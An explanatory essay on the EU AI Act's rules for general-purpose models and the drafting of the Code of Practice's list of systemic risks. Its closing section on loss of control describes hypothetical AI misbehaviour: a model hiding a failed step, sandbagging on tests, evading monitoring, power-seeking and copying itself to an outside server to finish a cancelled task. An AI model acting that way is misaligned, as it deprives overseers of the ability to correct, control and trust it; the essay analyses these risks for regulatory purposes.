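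The November draft had used 10,000 business users as a threshold for the upper tier, alongside a compute threshold. Reach remains a criterion on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, according to which a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to ...". Under Article 51, however, reach does not automatically place a model in the upper tier, so a widely used but less capable model enters only if the Commission designates it.

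### The duties in each tier

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four main duties for all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires a provider to reduce a danger. The provider of a model just below the upper tier could document a known weakness and leave it in place without breaching Article 53.

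Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on its use. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption makes sense if documentation is meant to help other companies, since they can examine an open model themselves. It does not apply in the upper tier, where the concern is danger. LAION and Mistral thus got much of what they had wanted for small open models, though critics of open release secured this limit.

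Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the added duties of the upper tier. Providers must

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures;
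- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The article does not require outside testers. The legislators mentioned "internal or independent external testing" only in recital 114, where they allowed either, as appropriate. In recital 115 they explained that security should protect against leaks, theft and unauthorised release of a model, which matter more for more dangerous models.

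The duty to address risks from development also has a gap. Article 3(63) excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer that never releases a dangerous model and uses it only in its own laboratory may be able to argue that the duties do not apply.

### Codes of practice

Under Article 56, the AI Office helps draw up codes covering the duties in both tiers, and may invite providers, national authorities, researchers and civil society to take part. A code must identify the "type and nature" of the systemic risks and set out how providers should assess and manage them. These measures must be proportionate and take account of the "severity and probability" of each risk.

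That last phrase brings expected-value reasoning into an article of the law. The drafters of a code must consider both how probable a risk is and how severe it would be, so they cannot dismiss a risk only because it is improbable or treat severity alone as decisive. The legislators gave them no formula for weighing a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Signing a code is voluntary, but a provider that uses neither a code nor a standard has the same duties and must justify its own methods to the Commission. The Commission could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

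Kutterer saw advantages in this arrangement because companies can update a code faster than legislators can amend a law and can promise more than the law requires. She also warned that it would depend on companies reporting on themselves and being willing to cooperate.

The Act originally allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union", as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, which reflects the changes of 2026, no longer includes that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of national representatives. This assessment still matters in practice. The Commission said of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content that, without such an assessment, following the code would not have the same legal value as evidence of compliance.

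### Recital 110, phrase by phrase

The Act's examples of systemic risk are in recital 110 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 110*). The draft of 6 December, the first day of the final trilogue, already contained nearly the same wording. Much of that wording closely follows three other documents: the Digital Services Act of 2022, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers of October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023.

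| Risk in recital 110 | Closest earlier wording | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health and safety | Partly the Digital Services Act (public health) | Safety in general |
| Harm to "democratic processes, public and economic security" | Digital Services Act | Democracy and security |
| "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" | Digital Services Act | Online content and fundamental rights |
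| Intentional misuse, or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic risk |
| Lower barriers to developing or using CBRN weapons | G7 code | Catastrophic risk |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | G7 code | Security, catastrophic at the extreme |
| Control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure | G7 code | Security, catastrophic at the extreme |
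| Models that copy themselves or train other models | G7 code | Catastrophic risk |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | G7 code | Fundamental rights |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | G7 code | Democracy and fundamental rights |
| A chain reaction that could affect "an entire city" | G7 code | Large-scale harm of any kind |

The opening sentence follows the pattern of Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the spread of illegal content and any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health. The AI Act changes "foreseeable" to "reasonably foreseeable", a term from product-safety law.

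In the next sentence, the legislators wrote that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend on its reliability, fairness and security, its autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and whether users can remove its "guardrails". AI safety researchers commonly worry about autonomy and removable safeguards, but people concerned about fraud or abusive images also have reason to care about the safeguards.

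The list of catastrophic risks comes after the words "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to". The phrase about human intent is almost verbatim from the Bletchley Declaration, and the rest of the list follows the G7 code. The drafters edited the list only lightly, and the item on cyber capabilities is missing a word. The G7 code resembled the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023, which already mentioned lower barriers to weapons development and models that "self-replicate".

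The AI Act's wording on catastrophic risks therefore came most directly from diplomacy, although people who feared such risks had influenced that diplomacy. France, Germany and Italy had endorsed both international documents weeks earlier, so it would have been awkward for them to object to the same words in a recital. Kutterer thinks the debate about existential risk, the precedent of the Digital Services Act and time pressure probably all shaped this part of the agreement. This is her judgement, and she does not cite anyone who was at the negotiations.

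The largest harm in the recital is one that affects an entire city, field of activity or community. The legislators did not mention extinction or any other harm to humanity as a whole.

They also linked the AI Act to the Digital Services Act. If a very large platform or search engine embeds a general-purpose model, its provider is presumed to meet the corresponding duties of the AI Act by managing risk under the Digital Services Act, unless significant systemic risks appear that the latter does not cover. Weapons development and loss of control would probably fall under that exception. Kutterer objects that this presumption only fits platforms that developed the model themselves, and that smaller models outside the upper tier may create some of the same risks.

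### Why it matters that the list is in a recital

Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties, and the Court of Justice held in Nilsson (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. To fine a provider, the Commission would therefore have to show that the provider had failed to assess or mitigate a "systemic risk" under Article 55, and that the danger met the definition in Article 3(65).

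Weapons risks should fit the definition of systemic risk without difficulty. A model that makes it much easier to spread a deadly virus threatens public health and public security, and the definition names both. Discrimination has a similar basis in the definition's reference to fundamental rights. Loss of control has the weakest basis, because the Commission would have to rely on the general words "safety" and "society as a whole", and a provider could reply that nobody can reasonably foresee such an event.

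The recital is most useful against that reply, because a provider will find it hard to claim that self-replication and problems of control had never occurred to it after legislators named them as risks that need attention. A court could still decide that a named risk is not yet reasonably foreseeable in a particular model. The wording gives providers some help, since the legislators wrote that international approaches had identified these risks, without themselves asserting that models pose them. But the sentence begins with "In particular" and directly follows the account of systemic risks, so it more naturally reads as giving examples of them.

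Putting the list in a recital also left the drafters of the code of practice to decide which risks the code would cover. If Article 55 had required every provider in the upper tier to test for help with biological weapons and for loss of control, the drafters could not have left those tests out. Instead, they received a list of examples and an instruction to identify the type and nature of the risks themselves.

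### Are the definitions circular?

Kutterer criticises the "tautologically structured definitions" at the centre of the agreement. A model is in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is then defined as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. One can therefore classify a model without finding out whether it is dangerous.

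The definitions are not strictly circular, because "the most advanced models" refers to something outside them, and regulators can compare a new model with the leading ones. Article 3(65) also sets a separate condition, that a risk must threaten public health, safety or another listed interest. The more serious problem is that the comparison is relative, so a model slightly behind the leaders could fall short of the definition while being just as dangerous. The same problem complicates updating the compute threshold.

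The July 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" had avoided this problem by defining frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and using compute only to identify such models. EU legislators adopted the compute measure but not the paper's definition. Kutterer found it unclear whether the paper's term "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" meant the same as "high-impact capabilities".

A relative definition was defensible because nobody in December 2023 had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, and a law that depended on such tests would have had little effect at first. The relative definition told companies at once who had to start testing. The right of rebuttal lets a provider argue from its model's actual risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Kutterer expected the vagueness to encourage rebuttals. If so, the burden would fall mainly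 on the Commission, which has to decide each case.

### Hacker's case for stricter rules

Two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, published *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023). He approved of the duties for upper-tier models and of the codes of practice, but called the minimum standards for other models "extremely toothless". He wanted cybersecurity, red-teaming and measures against illegal content for every foundation model. He also wanted outside red-teamers for upper-tier models and access for independent researchers.

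Part of his case was economic and did not depend on any view about catastrophe. He made the familiar argument that fixing a flaw once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in every product. He cited an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that compliance would add only about 1% to development costs for models trained with around 10^24 FLOP.

His proposals on thresholds did depend on arguments about severe risks. He believed that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and one or two other models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and urged the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 to include GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He also recommended a ban on publishing capable open models, even at about 10^23 FLOP, because users can remove the safeguards and might use the models for malware or for biological and chemical terrorism.

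Hacker's proposed ban would have covered the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download in July 2023 and thousands of people already had. That version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A ban at that level would have been justified only if such models gave attackers substantial help beyond what they could find elsewhere, but the studies he mentioned were about how easily users can remove safeguards. His proposal to lower the upper tier's threshold was more moderate, since it would have required testing without forbidding release. It is also somewhat less urgent now, because many more models exceed 10^25 FLOP.

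### A biology model outside the rules

Hacker's worry about smaller models also arises in biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of models that predict and design proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Such tools can help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but the researchers fear that they could also help someone design a pathogen that is more dangerous or evades vaccines.

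They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based this on their own qualitative judgement, not on experiments. They acknowledged that their scheme simplifies practical obstacles, such as getting materials and access to a laboratory. They also cited Peppin and others, who argued in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

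Even if ESM3 is dangerous, the duties on systemic risk probably do not apply to it. The Commission can put a model in the upper tier only if it is a general-purpose model, meaning one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all within protein biology. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general, which gives some support for including ESM3, since its smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters. But ESM3 does not generate human language, so it seems to fail the language test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which also list models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

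The result is odd, because Annex XIII lists "biological sequences" among the inputs and outputs to consider. The Commission can take these into account for a chatbot that also handles genetic data, but not for a specialised tool that handles nothing else. In January 2024, Kutterer had asked why highly capable narrow models should escape rules that apply to general ones. The legislators had built the upper tier onto a category meant for models with many uses, although a narrow model can also help with a weapon.

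Qureshi and colleagues weaken their case with an apparent mistake about compute. They report that the smallest ESM3 model, which anyone can download, used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models. But training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 771 billion tokens takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula. The higher figure matches the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an online service with safety filters. The downloadable version therefore seems to meet neither the compute guideline nor the language one. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, also said it had filtered the training data to make the open model worse at handling proteins of concern, such as viral proteins.

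The researchers propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the present law, or it could drop the language test from its non-binding guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) or its planned biotechnology law.

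Designation would be the quickest option, but a provider could challenge it in court, and a broad reading of "generality" might bring in many harmless scientific models. An amendment would address the problem more directly, because it would tie the duties to the harm a model can do to public health and security. It would also require legislators to decide how dangerous a specialised model must be before the duties apply, a decision they avoided in December 2023 by comparing general-purpose models with one another.

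## Choosing the risks named in the Code of Practice

The AI Act required the Code of Practice to identify the systemic risks that providers in the upper tier should assess. The thirteen independent experts who drafted the Code had only a broad definition and the examples in recital 110 to work from. They chose the risks over three drafts and a final text, from September 2024 to July 2025. In every version, providers had to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Assessing discrimination was compulsory in the first two drafts but optional in the third, and people who had negotiated the Act protested that this change narrowed the law.

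### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office started work on the Code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. They came from AI companies, businesses that build on their models, industry associations, civil society, rights holders and universities. National governments followed the drafting through the AI Board, a committee of their representatives. Public bodies from outside the EU could observe.

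The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had put themselves forward, and excluded anyone with a financial interest in the outcome. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists them by working group:

- **Transparency and copyright:** Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, with Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard as vice-chairs.
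- **Risk assessment:** Matthias Samwald, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl.
- **Technical risk mitigation:** Yoshua Bengio, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar.
- **Governance:** Marietje Schaake, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

The nine people in the last three groups wrote the rules on systemic risk. Bengio had signed both extinction-risk statements of 2023, and Anderljung was lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", the July 2023 paper that suggested a compute threshold. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament.

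Participants could comment in meetings or in writing, but the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had only until noon on 28 November to rate and comment on each measure in the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). That survey received 354 responses, and the survey on the second draft received 336.

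Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The chairs announced plans for extra workshops with civil society groups and downstream companies only alongside the third draft (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Providers, whose cooperation a voluntary code needs, therefore had separate access to the chairs for most of the process.

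### Four versions of the list

The table shows each version's requirements for providers. "Consider" means that a provider has to think about the risk when deciding which risks are systemic, but may conclude that this one is not.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
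| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Consider |
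| Disinformation | Compulsory, under manipulation | Not named | Optional | Consider, as "false content" |
| Privacy | Optional | Consider | Optional | Consider |
| Environment | Optional | Consider | Absent | Consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six compulsory risks without explaining how the drafters had chosen them. The drafters asked participants to suggest criteria and further risks, and asked what to do about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual images made without consent, which were not on the list.

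Five weeks later they supplied criteria. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they explained that they had started from the Act's definition and then looked at the nature of each risk. They asked whether the harm could come quickly, set off further harm or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people or events could cause it. They also applied three practical tests:

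- Major international documents recognise the risk. Their examples included the G7 code and an international scientific report that Bengio himself chaired.
- A model's provider can meaningfully assess it.
- Companies, scientists or others have already shown that some aspects of it can be assessed.

The drafters also wrote that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves. This is probably why automated AI research, which is a capability, became one of the examples under loss of human oversight. They placed it there because it could speed up AI development unpredictably. The drafters removed the words "disinformation" and "misinformation" from the entry on manipulation without explaining why. But they now tied manipulation to "high-impact capabilities" such as persuasion and autonomy, which brought it closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk.

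The AI Office added a note to that draft saying that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code, and that the list might therefore belong in official guidelines instead. The Office was already wary of letting the chairs define a term in the law.

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025, but Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that it appeared only on 11 March. The draft's compulsory list had four risks, which Hugging Face's response to the draft, *EU AI Act*, gives as cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination had moved to a second list of risks "for potential consideration". The drafters' summary of the changes described these as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

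The reason seems to have been a stricter reading of Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), gave that explanation at the time. The nine drafters came close to confirming it in a statement published with the final text, where they called this condition the "core component" of the definition. In December they had attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies, rather than to its capabilities, so it had fit the stricter reading poorly from the start.

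A company's most advanced model might be biased against older job applicants and be used in hundreds of recruitment tools. The first two drafts of the Code would have required the company to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third would have allowed it to skip that assessment.

### The lawmakers' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reproduces the letter in full. Five of the eight were sitting members of the European Parliament: Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky. Two more were former members. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the governments in the talks as a minister in the Spanish presidency, so the complaint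 came from both the Parliament's side and the governments' side. Dragoș Tudorache, the Parliament's lead negotiator alongside Benifei, did not sign.

The signatories wrote that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They feared that providers might adopt extreme political positions, help foreign interference in elections or spread illegal content without having to assess any of these risks.

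They first cited the AI Act itself. Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and "society as a whole" alongside public health and safety. Recital 110 gives discrimination and disinformation as examples of systemic risk, and Article 1 includes protecting fundamental rights and democracy in the Act's purpose.

They also argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the upper tier with that of which risks the providers of those models must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it belongs in the upper tier, but the lawmakers saw no reason to consider capabilities again when deciding which risks its provider must assess. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, which requires any platform that is large enough to assess every kind of systemic risk the law lists.

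Finally, they cited the settled case law of the Court of Justice, under which only the legislature may set the essential rules on a subject. If the Act requires providers to assess risks to fundamental rights, a code of practice cannot release them from that duty.

The second step is the most doubtful. The condition about high-impact capabilities appears both in the rules on which models enter the upper tier and in the definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be "specific to" those capabilities. The lawmakers left that requirement out when they quoted the definition, and their reading would give it almost no effect. However, "specific to" can mean "found only in" or, more loosely, "characteristic of". A more capable model may increase the risk of large-scale discrimination because employers and banks trust it with more decisions. Recital 110 supports the looser meaning, since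 legislators would hardly have chosen examples that their definition excluded.

The drafters partly answered the third step in the preamble to the third draft, where they wrote that a gap in the Code did not release providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55 would still apply, so a provider could follow the whole Code and still break the law. But companies sign a code largely to avoid that uncertainty, and few were likely to look for risks that the drafters had called optional.

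### Rights groups, researchers and companies

Other participants worried about the practical effects. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), a group of organisations pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, so if a provider did not select discrimination, nobody else would check for it either. The provider could also decline to tell the companies building on its model about the risk. The omission might last, because the Code was meant to prepare the way for a European technical standard.

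CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had taken part in three of the four working groups and objected that the draft moved away from the spirit of the Act. WITNESS, which helps people document abuses on video, made a similar complaint about fundamental rights in *EU AI Act* (2025). CDT argued from international practice. The Act directs the drafters to take international approaches into account, and the International AI Safety Report of 2025 had treated privacy and the environment as systemic risks. According to CDT, the third draft made the privacy risk optional and left out the environmental one.

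People could worry about catastrophe without dropping the other risks. Uuk and colleagues had included both kinds in their taxonomy, and suggested that such risks could make one another more severe and more likely. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, wrote its narrower *Example Safety and Security Framework* as a sample of the safety policy that the third draft would require. The sample addressed "potential catastrophic risks", and METR said it did not represent its own view of an ideal policy.

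Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected to the list for the opposite reason to the lawmakers. It wanted providers to have more freedom to choose which risks to assess, so that they could concentrate on immediate problems instead of predicting the technology years ahead. It considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four compulsory risks, and feared that having to assess all four would shut out small developers and researchers. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), on the first draft, had already warned that better-documented risks would get too little attention. Hugging Face therefore shared the rights groups' doubts about priorities but opposed their proposal for a longer compulsory list.

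Meyer reported that the large American developers and their government had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that tighter European rules for American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake". Benifei thought this pressure might have influenced the third draft. "I think there is pressure coming from the United States", he told Meyer, adding that concessions would never satisfy the Trump administration. He did not point to any American request about discrimination or democracy. Virkkunen had previously insisted that the EU applied its technology rules equally to companies from every country.

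### What the drafters changed

Schaake replied on the drafters' behalf two days after the letter. She welcomed the lawmakers' suggestions on wording and promised further talks. Benifei had met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent the letter, and after the meeting he expected changes.

The drafters made changes but kept the distinction between two classes of risk. The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out five types of risk that apply when a provider identifies systemic risks, one for each interest that Article 3(65) protects, including fundamental rights. The provider must compile a list of possible risks of these types, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The examples also include sexual images made without consent, which had been an open question in November, and the concentration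 of power, which neither 2024 draft had mentioned. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) accordingly describes identifying risks to fundamental rights as part of signatories' commitments.

The provider then decides which of the risks on its list are systemic. In the final text, a systemic risk has three "essential characteristics", one of which is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. In the recruitment example, the company could no longer ignore age discrimination, but it could conclude that the risk is not systemic because smaller models show the same bias. It has no such choice about CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, because the Code already specifies them as systemic risks.

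The lawmakers therefore prevailed on which interests the Code should protect, but not on capabilities. The drafters also asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They softened the result in places by adding abilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the factors a provider has to consider, and by mentioning exploitation based on protected characteristics in the entry on manipulation.

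When the Commission released the Code in July, its public explanation still began with fundamental rights. ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* quotes a statement that lists risks to "fundamental rights and safety" before chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Readers would not learn from it that providers had to assess the weapons and loss-of-control risks but could rule out risks to fundamental rights.

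### Why the catastrophic risks stayed

The drafters' criteria for choosing risks did not require a harm to have happened. Most of the criteria about a risk's nature, such as speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to do great damage, fit an engineered pandemic much better than biased recruitment. Evidence of past harm cannot explain the choice, because by 2025 researchers had documented discrimination by automated systems for years, while nobody had caused mass deaths with the help of a general-purpose model or permanently lost control of one.

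From December 2024 the drafters instead invoked the precautionary principle for risks that science could not yet fully assess, and wanted providers to extrapolate from current research trends. In the first two drafts they suggested that a provider facing a severe but uncertain risk might have to act against it or "robustly demonstrate" that it was extremely unlikely. This is close to the burden of proof that the signatories of the pause letter had wanted in 2023.

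The ability to test for a risk also counted, which made discrimination harder to include. University Paris Nanterre (2024) submitted comments from forty researchers concerned mainly with bias. They argued that nobody can judge an algorithm in isolation, because its effects depend on the data and the purpose for which people use it. That is a good reason to worry about bias, but also a reason to doubt that a model's developer can measure it for every later use. Their example was India's biometric identity system, where an error rate of one in a thousand would affect about 1.4 million of the country's 1.4 billion people (the researchers wrote 13 million). A small error rate can do large-scale harm if enough people depend on the system, but the harm comes more from the system's reach than from any advanced capability.

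Recital 110 gave the drafters authority for including the catastrophic risks, and they cited it when they introduced the final four risks. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, so leaving out any of these would have been hard to defend. But it covers discrimination just as clearly, and it does not use the word "manipulation", the fourth risk. The recital can therefore explain why the drafters listed three of the four risks, but not why they removed discrimination.

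The choice of experts shows most clearly in the detail. The first draft already listed "power-seeking", "colluding" with other models and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources of risk. These ideas come from AI safety research and go well beyond the recital's brief mention of control and human intent. Different chairs might have covered the subject briefly and cautiously. Still, the same nine people had twice included discrimination among the compulsory risks, so their backgrounds alone cannot explain the change in March.

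Company practice made it easier to keep the catastrophic risks in the Code. The drafters preferred risks for which some assessment methods existed, and METR was able to build its sample policy by combining the third draft with elements common to companies' own safety policies. But OpenAI had also listed bias and disinformation among the risks of GPT-4, so a list based on what companies already examined could have included them. The drafters did not simply copy the industry either, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final chapter went far beyond current practice.

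The law, the experts and the companies' tests all supported keeping the catastrophic risks. The drafters changed how strictly they read the definition between December and March, but the documents do not contain the reason. The AI Office's lawyers may have insisted on the change, since the drafters later spoke of "challenging legal constraints". Providers may have argued for it in their workshops. The third draft also came out later than planned, a few weeks after Vance's speech. That timing is consistent with Benifei's suspicion but does not prove it. American pressure might help explain why discrimination lost its place, but it gave the drafters no reason to keep loss of control, which American companies would also have to assess.

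## What the final Code requires and how it is enforced

The list of four named risks specified what upper-tier providers had to assess, but not how to assess it or how much risk was too much. The Code's Safety and Security chapter of 10 July 2025 addresses both questions. A provider that signs the chapter sets its own risk limits and justifies them to the AI Office. It may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

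### The ten commitments

Under the European Commission's chapter, a provider commits itself to

1. write, apply and update a safety and security framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk;
2. identify the systemic risks of each model;
3. analyse each risk;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed;
5. add safety measures, such as filters on what the model produces;
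6. protect the model and its computers against theft and intrusion;
7. send the AI Office a report on each model;
8. make particular people responsible for risk and give them adequate resources;
9. track and report serious incidents;
10. keep records, and publish summaries where this helps to assess or reduce risk.

The second to sixth commitments work as a loop. If a provider finds a risk unacceptable, it adds protections and starts again from risk identification. It must complete the whole process before putting a model on the market, and repeat it if something seriously weakens its reasons for accepting the risk. Between these full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount.

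The Code is stricter than the Parliament's Article 28b, which did not forbid the release of a dangerous model. It is much weaker than what the signatories of the pause letter wanted, because the company itself decides whether to release a model. The AI Office does not license models. It may not receive the report on a model until the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith and has received an interim report.

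### Identifying loss of control in a new model

Loss of control is one of the four risks named in the Code, which defines it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A company that wants to sell a model in the EU therefore has to assess this risk, however unlikely it seems. This would apply, for example, to a model that can work on software projects for days without help.

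The company first looks for possible sources of the risk. The Code lists three main kinds: capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its setting allows it to do). The last column of the table describes the invented model.

| Kind of source | Examples in the Code | The company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Acting autonomously, planning far ahead, recognising a test, evading oversight, self-replication, automating AI research | Works alone for days and can set up other AI agents |
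| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent, resistance to having its goals changed, "power-seeking", "colluding" with other models | Sometimes hid a failed step in early tests |
| Affordances | Access to tools and computing power, little human oversight, weak security | Customers give it passwords and internet access |

The company has to write scenarios that combine these, because none of them is a loss of control in itself. A model that plans well but follows instructions may be harmless, and so may a badly behaved one that cannot get past its monitors. In one scenario, the model copies itself to an outside server to finish a task its operator has cancelled. In another, the company uses the model to build its successor, and the company's engineers gradually become unable to check the work.

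In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission refers providers to many of the same entries, including autonomy, long-term planning and the level of human oversight. It calls its views on agents preliminary because the technology is changing quickly.

### Modelling and estimating the risk

The company then gathers evidence from past incidents, forecasts and experts, and tests the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so that they might reveal unexpected behaviour. Loss of control is unusually difficult to test for because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. Testers need adequate time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they also need the model's written reasoning and a version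 with as few safeguards as possible.

With this evidence, the company models the risk by setting out the path from the model's behaviour to the harm. The Code does not prescribe a method. One common approach is to divide a scenario into steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The figures here are invented:

| Step | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
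| The model forms a goal that conflicts with its instructions | 10% | 1% |
| It evades the company's monitoring | 5% | 0.5% |
| It gains lasting access to outside computers | 10% | 1% |
| Nobody manages to contain it | 20% | 2% |
| All four | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The two estimates differ by a factor of ten at each step and 10,000 in the result. If the harm would cost €1 trillion, the expected loss is €100 million on the higher estimate and €10,000 on the lower. A company could justify almost any decision by choosing a figure within that range.

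The company must estimate both the probability and the severity of the harm, but the estimate can be very rough. The Code does not require figures like these. It allows numbers, words or a mixture, and one of its examples is a probability of "unlikely" combined with an impact of "high".

### Risk tiers and safety margins

The decision depends less on these estimates than on risk tiers, which the company defines in its framework. For each of the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though the company may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

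For loss of control, a company might define a tier that a model reaches if it evades the company's monitoring in at least half of a set of trials. The company's framework would describe in general terms the extra protections a model in that tier needs.

Suppose the new model succeeds in 35% of the trials. It seems to be below the tier, but the Code requires the company to include a safety margin for improvements after testing, errors in the tests and the possibility that protections will fail. If earlier test results were up to 10 percentage points too low, and the company expects later improvements to add another 8, the model could reach 53%. The company should then treat it as having reached the tier.

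The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no numerical limit for the margin or the tier. A competitor could choose a margin of 5 points and treat the same model as safe. It could also define the tier as 80% instead of half. Both companies would have to explain their choices to the AI Office.

### Outside evaluators

The Act leaves outside testing optional, but the Code normally requires companies to use independent evaluators in addition to their own testers. An evaluator must be independent of the company in its finances, operations and management. For the most capable models, the drafters thus restored something close to the external audits that the Parliament had dropped in 2023.

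Under one of the two exceptions, a company does not need outside evaluators if it looks for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

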